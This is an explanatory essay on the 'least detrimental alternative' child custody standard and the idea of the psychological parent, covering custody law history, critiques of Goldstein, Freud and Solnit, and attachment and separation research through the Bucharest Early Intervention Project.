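# The least detrimental alternative and the psychological parent

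## Custody law before 1973 and the book that proposed a new test

The least detrimental alternative is a standard for deciding where a child should live when the adults in the child's life disagree with one another or with the state. The law professor Joseph Goldstein, the child analyst Anna Freud and the child psychiatrist Albert Solnit (GFS) proposed it in 1973 in a short book, *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*. American judges at the time asked which home would be best for the child. GFS thought that no court could know this, and that the best outcome was usually out of reach by the time a child's home was in dispute. They wanted judges to choose the available placement that would do the least harm. They thought this would usually leave the child with the psychological parent, their term for the adult, related by blood or not, who meets a child's emotional needs through daily care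 and company.

The idea spread quickly. Nadine Taub, a law professor who organized a 1983 conference on the proposal, wrote in her introduction to the conference papers that its effect on child welfare law "would exceed any academician's wildest expectations" (Taub 1984, *Assessing the Impact of Goldstein, Freud, and Solnit's Proposals*). The proposal also drew objections from psychologists, social workers and lawyers, partly because GFS had set aside most judges' assumption that a child belongs with its blood parents unless they have failed badly.

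### Custody and the three kinds of dispute

Custody is the set of rights and duties that parents have toward a child, usually until the child turns eighteen. The encyclopedia entry *Child Custody*, which takes American law as its model, describes custody as mainly having the child live with you and making decisions about the child's health, welfare and way of life. A court can split these between different adults, and much of custody law consists of ways of doing so.

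Most custody disputes are between parents, typically at divorce. For a long time courts could order only sole custody, in which the child lived with one parent, who also made the decisions, and the other parent had a right to visit. Joint custody, in which the parents share the decisions and sometimes the child's time, dates only from the 1970s. Judges decide few of these cases. By one estimate, about 95 percent of custody orders follow an agreement between the parents, and a California study found that only 3.5 percent of cases needed a judge's decision. Courts can reopen any custody order, although many states have made that difficult because they want children to have some stability.

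A second kind of dispute arises when a parent wants a child back from someone else who has been raising the child, such as an aunt, grandparent, stepparent or foster parent.

In the third kind, the state acts against the parents. A juvenile court may step in when parents abuse a child or fail to provide food, shelter, medical care or supervision. It normally begins with services and supervision while the child stays at home. If those fail, the court can hold a hearing, remove the child and transfer custody to a public or private agency. The agency places the child in foster care, which is care by a family the state chooses and is intended to be temporary. The official goal is to return the child home. The parents lose daily care but keep their parental rights, which let them decide on religious training or major surgery and consent to or refuse an adoption.

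If the child cannot go home, the court may consider terminating parental rights, which permanently ends the legal tie between parent and child. The child can then be adopted, which gives the child new legal parents with the same standing as parents by birth. Foster care is meant to be temporary, and a court can undo it much more easily than termination or adoption, which are meant to last.

### From the father's right to the best-interests standard

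English common law gave custody to the father unless a court found him physically or mentally unfit, and judges treated this right as the counterpart of his duty to support the child. Moskowitz (1978) traces this rule and its successors in *Divorce-Custody Dispositions*. American courts were less strict. Some gave custody to whichever spouse was not at fault in the divorce, on the theory that a person who had behaved badly as a spouse would behave badly as a parent.

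A different idea appeared in *Chapsky v. Wood*, which the Kansas Supreme Court decided in 1881. A girl's parents had given her to her aunt, Mrs. Wood, in early infancy. The mother later died, and the father sued to get his daughter back. The court left the girl with the aunt who had raised her, which is the result GFS would have wanted ninety-two years later. The court held that a parent's right to custody is not an absolute right like a right of property, and that the paramount question is what will promote the child's welfare. In *Finlay v. Finlay* (1925), a New York court tied the same idea to the state's role as *parens patriae*, a protector of people who cannot protect themselves, and directed judges to do "what is best for the interests of the child." The rule that a court should make whatever order is best for the child is called the best-interests standard.

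Judges applying the standard soon adopted their own presumption that young children do better with their mothers. A Missouri court wrote in 1938 that there is "but a twilight zone between a mother's love and the atmosphere of heaven." California kept a statutory preference for mothers of children "of tender years" until 1970. A few legislatures let the child choose. Ohio let children of ten or older choose a parent unless that parent was unfit, which led to years of litigation over what "unfit" meant. In 1946 the legislature raised the age to fourteen and loosened the wording. Utah had a similar rule for children of ten but restored judges' discretion in 1969.

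By the early 1970s the presumptions that had once made custody cases fairly predictable were disappearing, leaving judges with only the bare standard. According to Taub, they used it in every contest between spouses, in many states in contests between parents and third parties, and in a few states when deciding whether to end parental rights.

Critics thought the best-interests standard was too vague to decide cases. The legal scholar Robert Mnookin argued this at length in 1975, and his *Child Custody Revisited* (2014) restates the argument that the standard requires reliable predictions about how a child will fare in each home and some agreement about which outcomes are good, and that courts have neither. Strauss and Strauss were harsher in their review of *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*, calling the law's commitment to best interests a false promise and a camouflage for rules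 that mostly served the competing adults.

The best-interests standard remains in use. According to *Determining the Best Interests of the Child*, a federal factsheet from Child Welfare Information Gateway, every state has a statute requiring courts to consider the child's best interests in certain decisions, but the term has no standard definition.

### The blood parent's stronger claim

When a parent and a non-parent disputed custody, the law favored the parent. Derdeyn, Rogoff and Williams (1978), in *Alternatives to Absolute Termination of Parental Rights After Long-Term Foster Care*, describe two doctrines that tended to produce this result. Under the "parental right" doctrine, the biological parent was entitled to custody unless someone could show that this would be detrimental to the child. The best-interests standard gave judges wide latitude on paper, but it often led to the same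 outcome because judges generally assumed that a child's best interests lay with the biological parent.

Foster parents were in the weakest position of all. Courts regarded them as something like employees of the agency, with many duties and few rights. The contract they signed described the placement as temporary, though many placements lasted for years. Derdeyn and colleagues report that the number of children in foster care rose from 287,000 in 1965 to an estimated 364,000 in 1975, and that a 1973 study in Massachusetts found an average stay of over five years. In a New York City study that followed children over time, 36 percent were still in care after five years. About two-thirds of those had lost contact with their parents, and 46 percent had been through three or more placements.

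In 1959, New York's highest court let an agency remove a girl of five and a half from the foster parents she had lived with for four and a half years. The couple had taken her in under the standard agreement, which committed them to preparing her for a return to her mother, but within the first year they decided they wanted to adopt her. The agency then moved to take her away. The court held the couple's attachment against them, faulting their "extreme of love, affection, and possessiveness." Ten years later, a California agency removed an eight-year-old boy from the foster parents who had raised him since he was three days old and placed him with another couple who wanted to adopt him. The foster parents had also petitioned to adopt him but could not get a hearing.

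Also in 1969, a federal court in Connecticut ruled in favor of a woman who had raised a heroin addict's daughter from the age of three months. A juvenile judge had shut her out of the hearing on the child's future. The federal court held that anyone who voluntarily takes on a parent's obligations has the same basic claim to a fair procedure as a legal parent. It left open who should get the child.

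In termination cases, judges often concluded that a parent's failings were too serious for the child to go home but not serious enough to justify ending the legal tie permanently. The child therefore stayed in foster care, which nobody had planned as a permanent arrangement. In *Foster Care*, published in the same year as GFS's first book, Mnookin (1973) criticized how judges decided to remove children in the first place. He pointed out that most of the children they removed came from poor families, and argued that the best-interests test left judges too free to impose their personal values on such families.

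### Three authors and four books

Goldstein (1923–2000) taught at Yale Law School. He had already used the book's central phrase in the title of an article, *Finding the Least Detrimental Alternative* (Goldstein, 1972). The book's attention to what a court can supervise after making an order is a lawyer's concern.

Anna Freud (1895–1982), the youngest child of Sigmund Freud, specialized in the psychoanalysis of children. The University of Oregon's *Anna Freud*, a short biography, traces her views on separation to the Second World War. After the family fled from Austria to England, she and her friend Dorothy Burlingham ran three nurseries in Hampstead, London, for children separated from their parents during the German bombing. *Infants Without Families*, their account of the nurseries, describes some children sucking their thumbs obsessively, rocking mechanically or knocking their heads against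 floors and cribs. Freud and Burlingham concluded that residential institutions produce abnormal development, and that a young child's emotional growth depends on attachment, the tie to a particular adult to whom the child turns for safety, above all the mother. They were skilled and close observers, but the children they observed were in group care in wartime, a very different position from that of a child whose divorcing parents both want custody.

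Anna Freud often traveled to the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, and courses she gave at Yale Law School led to her work with Goldstein and Solnit. Solnit (1919–2002), a professor of pediatrics and psychiatry, directed the Yale Child Study Center. He came to the subject as a clinician and shared with Freud the psychoanalytic theory behind the books.

The foundational book, *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* (1973), contains three guidelines for judges and a model statute. Some of its recommendations were drastic. Torrens, reviewing the revised edition, lists the main ones: an adoption should be final from the day of placement, the parent with custody should decide whether the other parent may visit, and the law should recognize long-term foster care as a kind of "common-law adoption." But in the extracts reproduced in the University of Oregon's *The Psychological Parent-Child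 Relationship*, Goldstein, Freud and Solnit write that the child's interests should be paramount "once, but not before" a placement becomes the subject of an official dispute. Until then, the parents should be free to raise the child as they see fit.

That qualification became the subject of the second book, *Before the Best Interests of the Child* (1979), in which GFS argued that the state is rarely justified in intervening in a family at all. They defended family autonomy, the freedom of parents to raise their children without state supervision, and confined intervention to narrow grounds. In the same year they reissued the first book with an epilogue replying to critics. They conceded there that they had oversimplified the subject, but still maintained that judges, whatever their authority, lack the capacity to manage a family's relationships. They also clarified that the custodial parent's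 control over visits was meant for cases in which the parents could not agree.

*In the Best Interests of the Child* (1986), with Sonja Goldstein as a fourth author, dealt with the professionals involved in these cases and the limits of what each is qualified to say. In 1996 the publisher collected the work in a single volume, *The Best Interests of the Child*. According to the jacket copy, reprinted in Wiener-Rogers Law Library's *The Best Interests of the Child* (2015), courts had cited the least detrimental alternative in more than a thousand custody cases since 1973. Both of the later books list Anna Freud as an author, although she died in 1982.

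### The proposal in brief

Solnit derives the standard from three principles in his conference paper, *Psychological Dimensions in Child Placement Conflicts*. The first is continuity. A child needs the unbroken presence of the same caring adults and, less importantly, the same surroundings and way of life. The second is the child's sense of time. A delay that seems short to an adult can be long and damaging to a young child, so a court should decide quickly and permanently, without making the child wait for an ideal home or for the adults to finish their quarrel. The third is the limit on what the law can do. A court can break the tie between a child and a parent, but it cannot create one or supervise it from day to day, and nobody can reliably predict how a child will turn out years later in either home. A child whose family has broken up has already been harmed, and a judge who searches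 for the best possible outcome will probably add to the harm. The judge should therefore choose the least detrimental alternative, meaning the available placement and the procedure for reaching it that are expected to harm the child least. For Goldstein, Freud and Solnit, this usually meant leaving the child with the adult who was already the psychological parent or, if there was none, finding someone likely to become one.

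## The psychological parent

To leave a child with the psychological parent, a judge needs to know what makes someone a psychological parent and which of the adults who want the child fits that description. In one sentence of their 1973 book, GFS defined a psychological parent as someone who "on a continuing, day-to-day basis, through interaction, companionship, interplay, and mutuality" meets a child's psychological needs. Three law professors, Alstott, Dailey and NeJaime (2022), adopted that sentence word for word in *Psychological Parenthood*, where they proposed rebuilding much of American family law around the idea.

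### The parts of the definition

The words "continuing, day-to-day" exclude absent adults. In the extracts reproduced by the University of Oregon, GFS write that a biological parent, an adoptive parent or "any other caring adult" can fill the role, but that an absent, inactive adult never can, whatever that person's biological or legal relationship to the child.

"Interaction" and "interplay" exclude care that is merely competent. GFS describe infants in institutions whose caretakers meet their physical needs impersonally and by routine. Such an infant may remain absorbed in its own body and take little interest in its surroundings. When the adult is emotionally involved, a psychological exchange develops alongside the feeding and washing, and the infant becomes interested in another person for the first time. "Companionship" covers the affection and company the child wants next. GFS thought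 the adult had to respond to these wants reliably for the relationship to become firm.

Mutuality means that the adult gets something from the relationship too. Solnit writes that parents at first invest more in a baby than the baby can return. They put up with this because they expect satisfaction later, and because caring for the child confirms their sense of self-worth. GFS expected both parent and child to bring hostile as well as loving feelings to the relationship, and they regarded the adolescent's struggle with its parents as inevitable and potentially useful.

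Solnit adds that the adult must want the child, a condition the 1973 sentence leaves implicit. He points out that adults can decide whether they want a baby, but the baby has no choice about needing an adult. A newborn needs an adult who wants her "on a continuing permanent basis," who is not necessarily the one related to her by blood.

Under this definition, a psychological parent need not be a good parent. GFS thought that an adult's good qualities did not help if the tie was missing, and that children could be deeply attached to adults with "impoverished or unstable personalities" and still progress emotionally. Closeness to an unfit adult can become a danger, because the child begins to identify with that adult. GFS accepted that the state must step in when this is extreme, though they thought that interfering with the tie would be very painful for the child even then. A judge who finds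 that someone is a child's psychological parent therefore still has to decide whether the child should stay with that person.

### How the tie forms

Solnit starts from Sigmund Freud's observation that humans are born less developed than most animals and stay helpless for much longer. The adult who protects an infant during that time becomes enormously important to it. By repeatedly feeding, holding and soothing the baby, the parent gets better at reading what it wants. The baby learns to hold on to the parent, at first physically and later psychologically. The child then reaches what psychoanalysts call object constancy, the ability to keep the parent in mind when the parent is out of the room or is being frustrating. In the GFS account, the child goes on to adopt the parents' attitudes, which gives it a stability that no longer depends on their presence. Solnit attributes the bond to this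 "hour-to-hour, day-to-day care" more than to blood ties.

This account qualifies the rule about absent adults. Someone who has never been around cannot become a psychological parent, but someone who already is one may remain so through an absence, more easily if the child is older and can keep the parent in mind. GFS made some allowance for this. In *Interview with Joseph Goldstein* (1984), Goldstein told his daughter Anne, a law student, that the guidelines in the second book included an exception for older children who might still have strong ties to an earlier caretaker.

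Solnit gives parents a second job, which he calls advocacy. A parent protects the child from dangers outside the home, represents the child in the neighborhood and the wider community, and stands between the child and the law. This helps explain why GFS wanted the psychological parent to have legal authority over the child as well as live with the child. A parent whom a social worker or a former spouse can overrule is less able to protect and speak for the child.

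### Blood, law, pay and visits

In most families the biological, legal and psychological parents are the same people, and Goldstein thought this preferable. The terms matter when different people fill these roles.

Goldstein gave an example of the difference between a legal parent and a psychological one. A girl had lived with the same foster family for five years. The couple wanted to adopt her but had put it off because one of them had been ill. A social worker new to the job read the file, concluded that the girl lacked a permanent home, and visited her at school to promise that the department would find her an adoptive family. The girl thought she was about to lose the two people she regarded as her real parents. A supervisor found out and stopped the plan. The social worker had treated adoption as the only kind of permanence. Goldstein thought courts made a similar mistake when they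 assumed that a child's legal parent was the child's family.

The paid caretaker is harder to exclude. The definition doesn't mention money, and a nanny who spends every day with a child she loves seems to satisfy all of it. Foster parents are paid by the state, and GFS were willing to recognize them. Two conditions might separate the nanny from the parent. Solnit required that the adult want the child permanently. Goldstein said in the interview that the state needs to identify a person responsible for the child's care, who may well raise the child with the help of nannies or the headmaster of a boarding school. These conditions can give a different answer from the definition. If a nanny has brought up a six-year-old whose parents are nearly always traveling, she has the stronger claim under the 1973 definition, but the parents have it under Goldstein's remark.

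Taub reports that GFS did not think a visiting parent could be a "true object for love, trust and identification." This view follows from their requirement of daily contact, and they used it to support exclusivity, the proposal that the parent with custody alone decides whom the child sees. The claim is too sweeping. A father who lived with his daughter for eight years and now sees her on Saturdays formed his tie to her under the conditions that GFS describe, and GFS themselves accept that an eight-year-old can keep a parent in mind between visits.

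Goldstein also argued that early common-law judges preferred the biological parent because they expected that person to be the continuing source of affection, nourishment and care. They preferred the father at first because they thought he had the means to provide for a child. An opponent could overcome the presumption for the biological parent by showing that someone else had been acting as the parent. Later courts, he said, kept the preference but forgot the reason for it, so the blood tie became "a shorthand, detached over time from its underlying function."

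If he is right, a court that returns a child to a biological parent who has never cared for it is misapplying the old rule. His history is probably too simple. It fits the link that judges drew between a father's right to custody and his duty of support. But the Kansas court in *Chapsky v. Wood* felt it had to deny that a parent's right was like a right of property, which suggests that some people understood it that way. Someone could also think that biological parents have a claim that doesn't depend on the child's needs. Anne Goldstein put a version of this to her father, asking whether natural parents should have constitutional rights that survive a child's removal. He replied that the critical word in her question was "natural." He supported strong rights for parents, and a matching right for children to be raised by them without interference, but he thought that biology created only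 a presumption about who the parents were.

### A father who appears after nine years

Goldstein described a case in which a foster family had raised a child from three weeks old to age nine. The biological father, who had never identified himself, then came forward and asked for the child. Under the definition, the foster parents are clearly the psychological parents, because they have provided all of the daily care and the father is a stranger to the child.

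This identifies the psychological parents but does not quite settle where the child should live. Anne Goldstein had asked whether her father would change his mind if evidence showed that never knowing one's natural parents did more harm than a long separation followed by a return. He said he would, and that the least detrimental alternative might then be to hand the nine-year-old to the stranger. He expected to be skeptical of any such finding, because it would contradict common experience, "but I could be convinced." The argument for leaving the child where it is therefore also depends on a claim about the harm of separation, which is a matter of evidence.

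The case becomes harder if the state was at fault. Suppose an agency had taken the baby only because the parents were poor. Goldstein said he would call such a removal child abuse by the state. If years had passed and the child's main ties were now to the new family, he still would not send the child back, though he thought the parents might be entitled to sue the state for money. The definition of a psychological parent takes no account of how an adult came to be looking after a child. This makes sense from the child's side, since a child's feelings do not depend on whether the placement was lawful. But it also means that an agency can strengthen a foster family's claim by letting a temporary placement drag on, and critics had complained that social workers did this. Goldstein answered that GFS opposed such delay and wanted agencies to keep up the child's ties to its first family. He also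 allowed that a society might decide to return children anyway, to protect poor or minority parents, provided it did not pretend to be doing so for the child's benefit.

The answer would also be less clear if the child had lived with the father for the first few years. In *Use and Abuse of the Power to Sever Family Bonds*, Davis (1984) drew on her three years as a family court judge in New York. She had interviewed children who, after years in care, were still adamant about wanting to go home or keep in touch with their biological families. GFS wanted the law to see the family as the child sees it. They assumed that the child would see the people who provide daily care as family, but the children in Davis's courtroom did not always do so.

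### Two parents who share the care

When a married couple disputes custody, Goldstein said, the mother and father should start out equal, and the court should identify who has actually cared for the child. This test works when one parent has provided nearly all the care, but if they have shared it evenly, both meet the definition of a psychological parent and the test does not help the court choose between them.

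Waters and Noyes, in *Psychological Parenting vs. Attachment Theory*, consider this the normal situation. Unless there has been abuse or gross neglect, they write, children will invariably be attached to both parents, and so "neither is the psychological parent." They add that the relative importance of a mother and a father changes as the child grows, and that parents matter as models, teachers and advocates as well as attachment figures. They say GFS largely ignored these other roles. This is a little unfair to Solnit, who gave advocacy as much weight as nurture.

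Alstott and colleagues start from the same fact and conclude that both adults are psychological parents. In their example, one parent does most of the childcare while the other works full-time. They say the working parent may well qualify, because the test is whether the child relies on that parent for security, comfort and guidance. West Virginia's former "primary caregiver" rule, by contrast, favored the parent who had done most of the daily work. Alstott and colleagues would have courts presume sole custody where there is one psychological parent and joint custody where there are two or more. Clear and convincing evidence of real and significant harm could rebut the presumption.

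This is a sensible reading of the definition, but GFS wanted a single decision-maker after a contested divorce, and a test that two people usually pass cannot identify one.

### A child with several mothers

The anthropologist Carol Stack thought the idea of the psychological parent had grown out of a particular kind of household. *Cultural Perspectives on Child Welfare* (Stack 1984) draws on her fieldwork in the Flats, her name for a poor Black neighborhood in a midwestern city. Children there often moved between the homes of female relatives. A child might live in turn with three or more women, and from the child's point of view several of them acted as mothers. A statistical study of 1,000 children in the Flats found that on average they spent at least a third of their time living with their father's relatives. Mothers asked relatives to keep a child when they lost a job, faced eviction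 or had some other hardship, and relatives rarely refused.

Stack did not think this was disorder, since the community had its own criteria for deciding when a relative had become a parent. The woman had to take on the main responsibilities of love, care, food, clothing and shelter. Like child welfare professionals, families discouraged strong bonds between children and people who were only looking after them briefly. Stack says she objects to what happens when overworked officials apply the theory to families they do not understand, not to the theory itself. She was an expert witness in a 1982 case in the Southeast in which a young child and an older sibling were moving between their mother's and aunt's households. The social worker could not cope with the changes and recommended removing the child.

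Anne Goldstein put this objection to her father, and he answered that it was "a misperception that we are talking about a single person." GFS preferred that a child grow up in a family, whether that was an extended family, two parents or one. At a minimum, the state had to be able to identify one person who was responsible for the child's care and would decide how to provide it. That person could raise the child among aunts, uncles, friends or neighbors, and the state should not intervene unless there was neglect or abuse. He also pointed out that continuity, as GFS defined it, includes a child's way of life, so if a child who grew up in a commune has to leave it for reasons unrelated to the commune, the state should look for a similar setting.

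On this view, the children in the Southeast should have stayed where they were, so Goldstein and Stack reach the same result. Some of Stack's evidence also fits Goldstein's view. On the island of St. Lucia, where relatives share the work of raising children, people still recognize one adult as primarily responsible for each child.

It is less clear that the books had said what Goldstein now said. The 1973 guidelines refer to adults who may become a child's "psychological parents," but elsewhere in the same extracts GFS write of the child's relationship with "a specific adult, the psychological parent." Other readers understood them to mean one parent. *The Good Mother*, which criticizes GFS, describes them as protecting a "dyadic relationship," meaning one between two people. Taub reports that David Fanshel, a social work expert at the conference, thought the idea of a sole caretaker might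 be outdated now that grandparents, aunts and uncles shared the caretaking.

Waters and Noyes trace the idea of a single psychological parent to Sigmund Freud. He held that each person has a fixed amount of mental energy, which he called libido, and invests it in the people who satisfy basic needs. A strong attachment to one person would therefore leave less for everyone else, so psychoanalysts concluded that an infant's tie to its mother nearly excludes other significant ties. Waters and Noyes say that researchers later abandoned this view of mental energy and found that most children are attached to several people.

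Goldstein's reply also replaces the test of emotional ties, on which Stack's objection rests, with a test of who is responsible for the child. The responsibility test works well as a limit on the state, since an official who can find one responsible adult has no reason to disturb the household. It works less well if the mother, the aunt and the grandmother all seek custody. Each may have raised the child for part of its life, and the court would have to ask about emotional ties again.

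### Identifying the parent

Waters was well placed to assess whether anyone could answer that question, because he had helped write *Patterns of Attachment* (1978), one of the main works on how infants behave toward their caregivers. He and Noyes report that finding out whether a young child is attached to a particular adult generally takes nine to twelve hours of observation, at home and in other everyday settings. Even then, a yes or no depends on a highly subjective clinical judgment. They say that whether the child cries when the adult leaves is worthless as evidence, though a judge might be inclined to notice it.

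Psychologists did have well-validated laboratory measures of the quality of a relationship, such as how confident an infant is that the caregiver will be available and responsive. These measures are useful only when the infant is clearly attached to the adult, and only between the ages of about twelve and twenty-four months, so a court deciding about a four-year-old could not use them. Waters and Noyes also write that neither theory nor research gives any basis for saying which of two adults a child is more strongly attached to, except in infancy, when it may be reasonable to assume that the attachment to the main caregiver is stronger.

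Davis heard much the same in court, where thoughtful psychiatrists testified that in many cases they could not single out one of several possible custodians as the child's psychological mainstay. She also heard as many as twenty or twenty-five urgent matters in a day, which left little time for a dozen hours of observation in any of them.

These limits matter little in cases like that of the unknown father. The history of who looked after the child is enough to show, without laboratory assessment, that a man the child has never met is not its psychological parent. The limits matter more when two or more adults have cared for the child, because the rule then requires a ranking of those adults and none exists.

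Alstott and colleagues are more confident. They say that courts are "clearly capable" of identifying a psychological parent and already do so when an unrelated adult claims custody. This shows that judges can reach a conclusion, but not that the conclusion is right. They partly concede this, noting that the science of evaluating attachment in individual cases "raises its own concerns" and citing a 2011 commentary that called for more valid and reliable measures. They recommend careful evaluations by experts, and accept that some judges will get it wrong because they think a clearer standard is worth those errors. They also make a fair point that a dispute over who is a psychological parent is much narrower than a dispute over everything that might be good for a child.

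Courts could avoid the measurement problem by counting time. GFS moved partly in this direction in their second book, which sets periods after which the law should presume that a child's ties have shifted to its new caretakers. Goldstein explained that one reason for erring toward long periods was the inexact means of measuring what time signifies to a child. Counting months is easy and predictable, but Alstott and colleagues insist that psychological parenthood is not "a totting-up of time spent." The 1973 definition supports them, since it concerns what passes between an adult and a child while they are together.

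GFS rejected the best-interests standard because it requires judges to know things that nobody knows. A judge who must decide which of two devoted parents a five-year-old needs more has the same problem, and the word "psychological" may make the decision look more scientific than it is. Stack observes that social workers often find it hard to identify the psychological parent even when the family and the child do not. This suggests that officials could learn a good deal by asking them, although in a custody dispute the family members themselves disagree.

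## Continuity of care and the harm of separation

GFS thought that children do not recover easily from losing a psychological parent, and that breaking the tie can do damage that lasts into adulthood. Judges took up the idea within a few years. In *Reflow v. Reflow* (1976), which Taub quotes, an Oregon appeals court called continuity in a single stable family "probably the most important single element necessary to a child's wholesome development," and noted that it had quoted GFS several times.

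The argument for leaving children where they are has four steps:

1. A young child's development depends on a lasting tie to a caring adult.
2. Breaking the tie harms the child seriously, and the harm lasts.
3. The harm comes from the separation itself, whatever led to it and whatever follows.
4. A court should therefore not disturb a placement in which a child has formed such a tie.

The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that separation itself harms children. If it does so whatever the circumstances, a careful move is nearly as bad as a careless one. But if children suffer mainly because their parents fought beforehand, or because strangers looked after them badly afterward, a court could move a child fairly safely by choosing the right moment and the right people.

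### Freud's theory of loss

Sigmund Freud's theory of mental energy led psychoanalysts to expect that an early loss would do great damage. Freud regarded a baby's love for its mother as the strongest a person ever has and the model for every later one. People never give up such a bond willingly, and losing it is intensely painful. Psychoanalysts expected the pain to be worst in early childhood, because an infant has invested almost all its mental energy in one person and has few ways of coping with stress.

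The theory also explained why the harm would last. According to Waters and Noyes, psychoanalysts thought that a child who loses a parent first tries to get the parent back and, if that fails, copes by reducing the risk of being hurt that way again. An adult who cannot love anyone might still be protecting himself against another loss like the one he suffered at two. Goldstein similarly said in *Interview with Joseph Goldstein* that each move damages a foster child's capacity to form meaningful relationships and feel secure, by an amount that depends on the child's age.

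### Bowlby's theory of attachment

The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby kept many of Freud's observations but dropped his idea of mental energy. In a project lasting more than twenty-five years, he asked what an infant's behavior would have achieved in the environment where humans evolved. Babies fear the dark, looming objects and being left alone. When they are tired, ill or in a strange place, they look for a particular adult and try to stay close. Bowlby compared this behavior to how other animals avoid predators.

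*Attachment Goes to Court* (Forslund, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021), a consensus statement by seventy attachment researchers, describes how attachment works. A child tries to stay within a certain distance of the adults it is attached to. When it is hurt, ill, frightened or separated from them, it tries to get closer by crying, reaching or following. It calms down once it sees that the adult is there and will respond. The researchers call such an adult a safe haven, and also a secure base from which the child can explore. Children build these attachments over months of contact, and observers can usually detect them only in the last quarter of the first year. Children become attached even to adults who reject or abuse them.

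Bowlby's theory supports the claim that young children depend on familiar adults, but it undermines some of GFS's stronger claims. It allows a child to have several safe havens at once. Bowlby at first thought one relationship had special importance, but Forslund and colleagues report that he later changed his mind. His theory also implies that the circumstances of a separation matter, since a child who stays with a familiar grandmother still has a safe haven, while a child alone in a hospital ward does not. An early loss affects later development only in combination with the child's experiences before and after it.

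Waters and Noyes consider GFS's theory incorrect but think that, within limits, it produces reasonable guidelines. They worry that courts may make the right decision for the wrong reasons, then apply those reasons to cases where they lead to the wrong one. Since a mistaken theory can still lead to a correct prediction, the argument for continuity depends on what happens to children who lose the adults they are attached to.

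### The studies from 1943 to 1962

GFS cited studies, published between 1943 and 1962, of children who had lost their parents early or spent long periods away from them. Much of this research linked early loss to later criminality, personality disorders, intellectual difficulties and depression.

Researchers could not randomly assign children to lose their parents, so they studied children in orphanages, foster homes and hospitals. Any harm to a child in an orphanage could have come from losing its parents, from living in the orphanage, or from the poverty, illness or violence that had brought it there.

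Many researchers also interviewed adolescents or adults who already had serious problems and asked about their childhoods. Waters and Noyes point out that this method leaves out everyone who lost a parent and turned out well. If 30 to 40 percent of juvenile thieves had an early separation, it does not follow that 30 to 40 percent of separated children become thieves.

The share of thieves who lost a parent early can be much larger than the share of children with an early loss who become thieves. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of a city's 10,000 children lose a parent early, and that 100 of the 10,000 become thieves, including 35 who lost a parent. Then 35 percent of the thieves had an early loss, but only 3.5 percent of the children with an early loss became thieves. A researcher who interviews only thieves never meets the 965 children who lost a parent and did not become thieves.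 The children who lost a parent still become thieves at about five times the rate of the others, a difference that may need explaining. But the researcher cannot calculate either rate from interviews with thieves alone, and even both rates would not establish whether the loss or the events around it made the difference.

GFS also relied on clinical experience, which has a similar bias. Psychoanalysts mostly see children with psychological problems and limited ways of coping. Waters and Noyes suggest that these children may be worse than most at dealing with a separation or forming new relationships.

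Psychologists were already reassessing the older research when GFS wrote. Katkin, Bullington and Levine (1974), in *Above and Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*, thought the greatest use of GFS's book might be as an example of "the wrong way to employ social science." Their references include a 1962 World Health Organization reassessment of maternal deprivation and a 1972 book by the British psychiatrist Michael Rutter, published the year before GFS's.

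### Losing a tie and never forming one

Rutter argued that researchers had confused what he called "deprivation", the breaking of a tie that a child has formed, with "privation", never having had the chance to form one. Waters and Noyes rely on a later edition of his book, published in 1981, which changes what the older studies mean for custody cases.

Psychiatrists had often blamed early separation from the mother for affectionless psychopathy, a condition in which adults feel no guilt and cannot form close relationships. Rutter found that it occurred mainly in people whose circumstances had kept them from forming any attachment before about age three. Long hospital stays, isolation in an institution or a series of placements could each prevent a very young child from forming one. The same experiences rarely produced the condition in older children who had already formed normal attachments.

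Rutter also compared children who had lost a parent through death with children whose parents had divorced. Children who lost a parent through accident or illness, with no history of family conflict, had a risk of delinquency little higher than that of other children. Waters and Noyes attribute the small increase to changes in how the surviving parent behaved. If separation itself caused delinquency, a parent's death should have been at least as damaging as a divorce, because it separates parent and child more completely. The quarrels that come before a divorce therefore seem to explain much of what researchers had blamed on the separation.

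The distress of losing an attachment figure was real, but Rutter thought it generally did not last long. It was less severe if someone the child knew took over in a familiar place. Boys suffered more than girls, and the distress also varied with the child's age and temperament, the quality of the lost relationship, and the presence of brothers and sisters. Later good experiences at school, with friends or in an adult love relationship could help to reverse the effects.

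Anna Freud's wartime nurseries had acted on a similar idea. Goldstein recalled that the staff kept each child's hairstyle the same and encouraged the parents who had stayed in London not to change theirs, so that they would recognize each other at once when the parents visited. Goldstein wanted foster parents to bring the child's rattle or crib from home, sing the child's usual bedtime songs, and keep a school-age child in the same school district. This advice makes sense only if the circumstances of a separation affect how much it hurts, so GFS in practice did not treat the separation as the whole cause of the harm.

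Rutter's findings do not show that it is safe to move children. A child who stays with an aunt while his mother is in hospital gets his mother back, but a child who moves permanently to strangers does not get back the adults he has lost. Waters and Noyes themselves say that courts and agencies clearly should not feel free to move children at will. But Rutter's distinction means that a court cannot use outcomes for children who grew up without any attachment to predict what will happen to a six-year-old who leaves a loving foster family.

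### The Bucharest trial

The strongest evidence about young children who have had little chance to form a tie comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the only randomized trial comparing foster care with institutional care. Its researchers began work in April 2001 in Bucharest's six institutions for young children. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, a follow-up published in 2026, reports that they screened 187 children and excluded 51 on medical grounds, such as genetic and fetal alcohol syndromes. The remaining 136 were between 6 and 31 months old and averaged 22 months.

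*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster care. Half went to foster families whom the researchers had found and trained, and the foster parents received a salary and help from the project's social workers. The other 68 children stayed in the institutions. Foster care was scarcely available in Bucharest at the time, so the trial did not deny them placements they would otherwise have had. The researchers also recruited 72 children of the same ages living with their own families. They assessed all three groups at 30, 42 and 54 months, and again at ages 8, 12 and 16. The trial formally ended at 54 months, when local authorities took over supervision of the foster homes.

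The children in foster care made a significantly better cognitive recovery than those who stayed in institutions. *Early stress exposure* reviews this result and suggests that leaving early may have been especially important, but considers it unclear what the trial shows about attachment. Later findings showed benefits beyond cognition, including the one reported in *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*.

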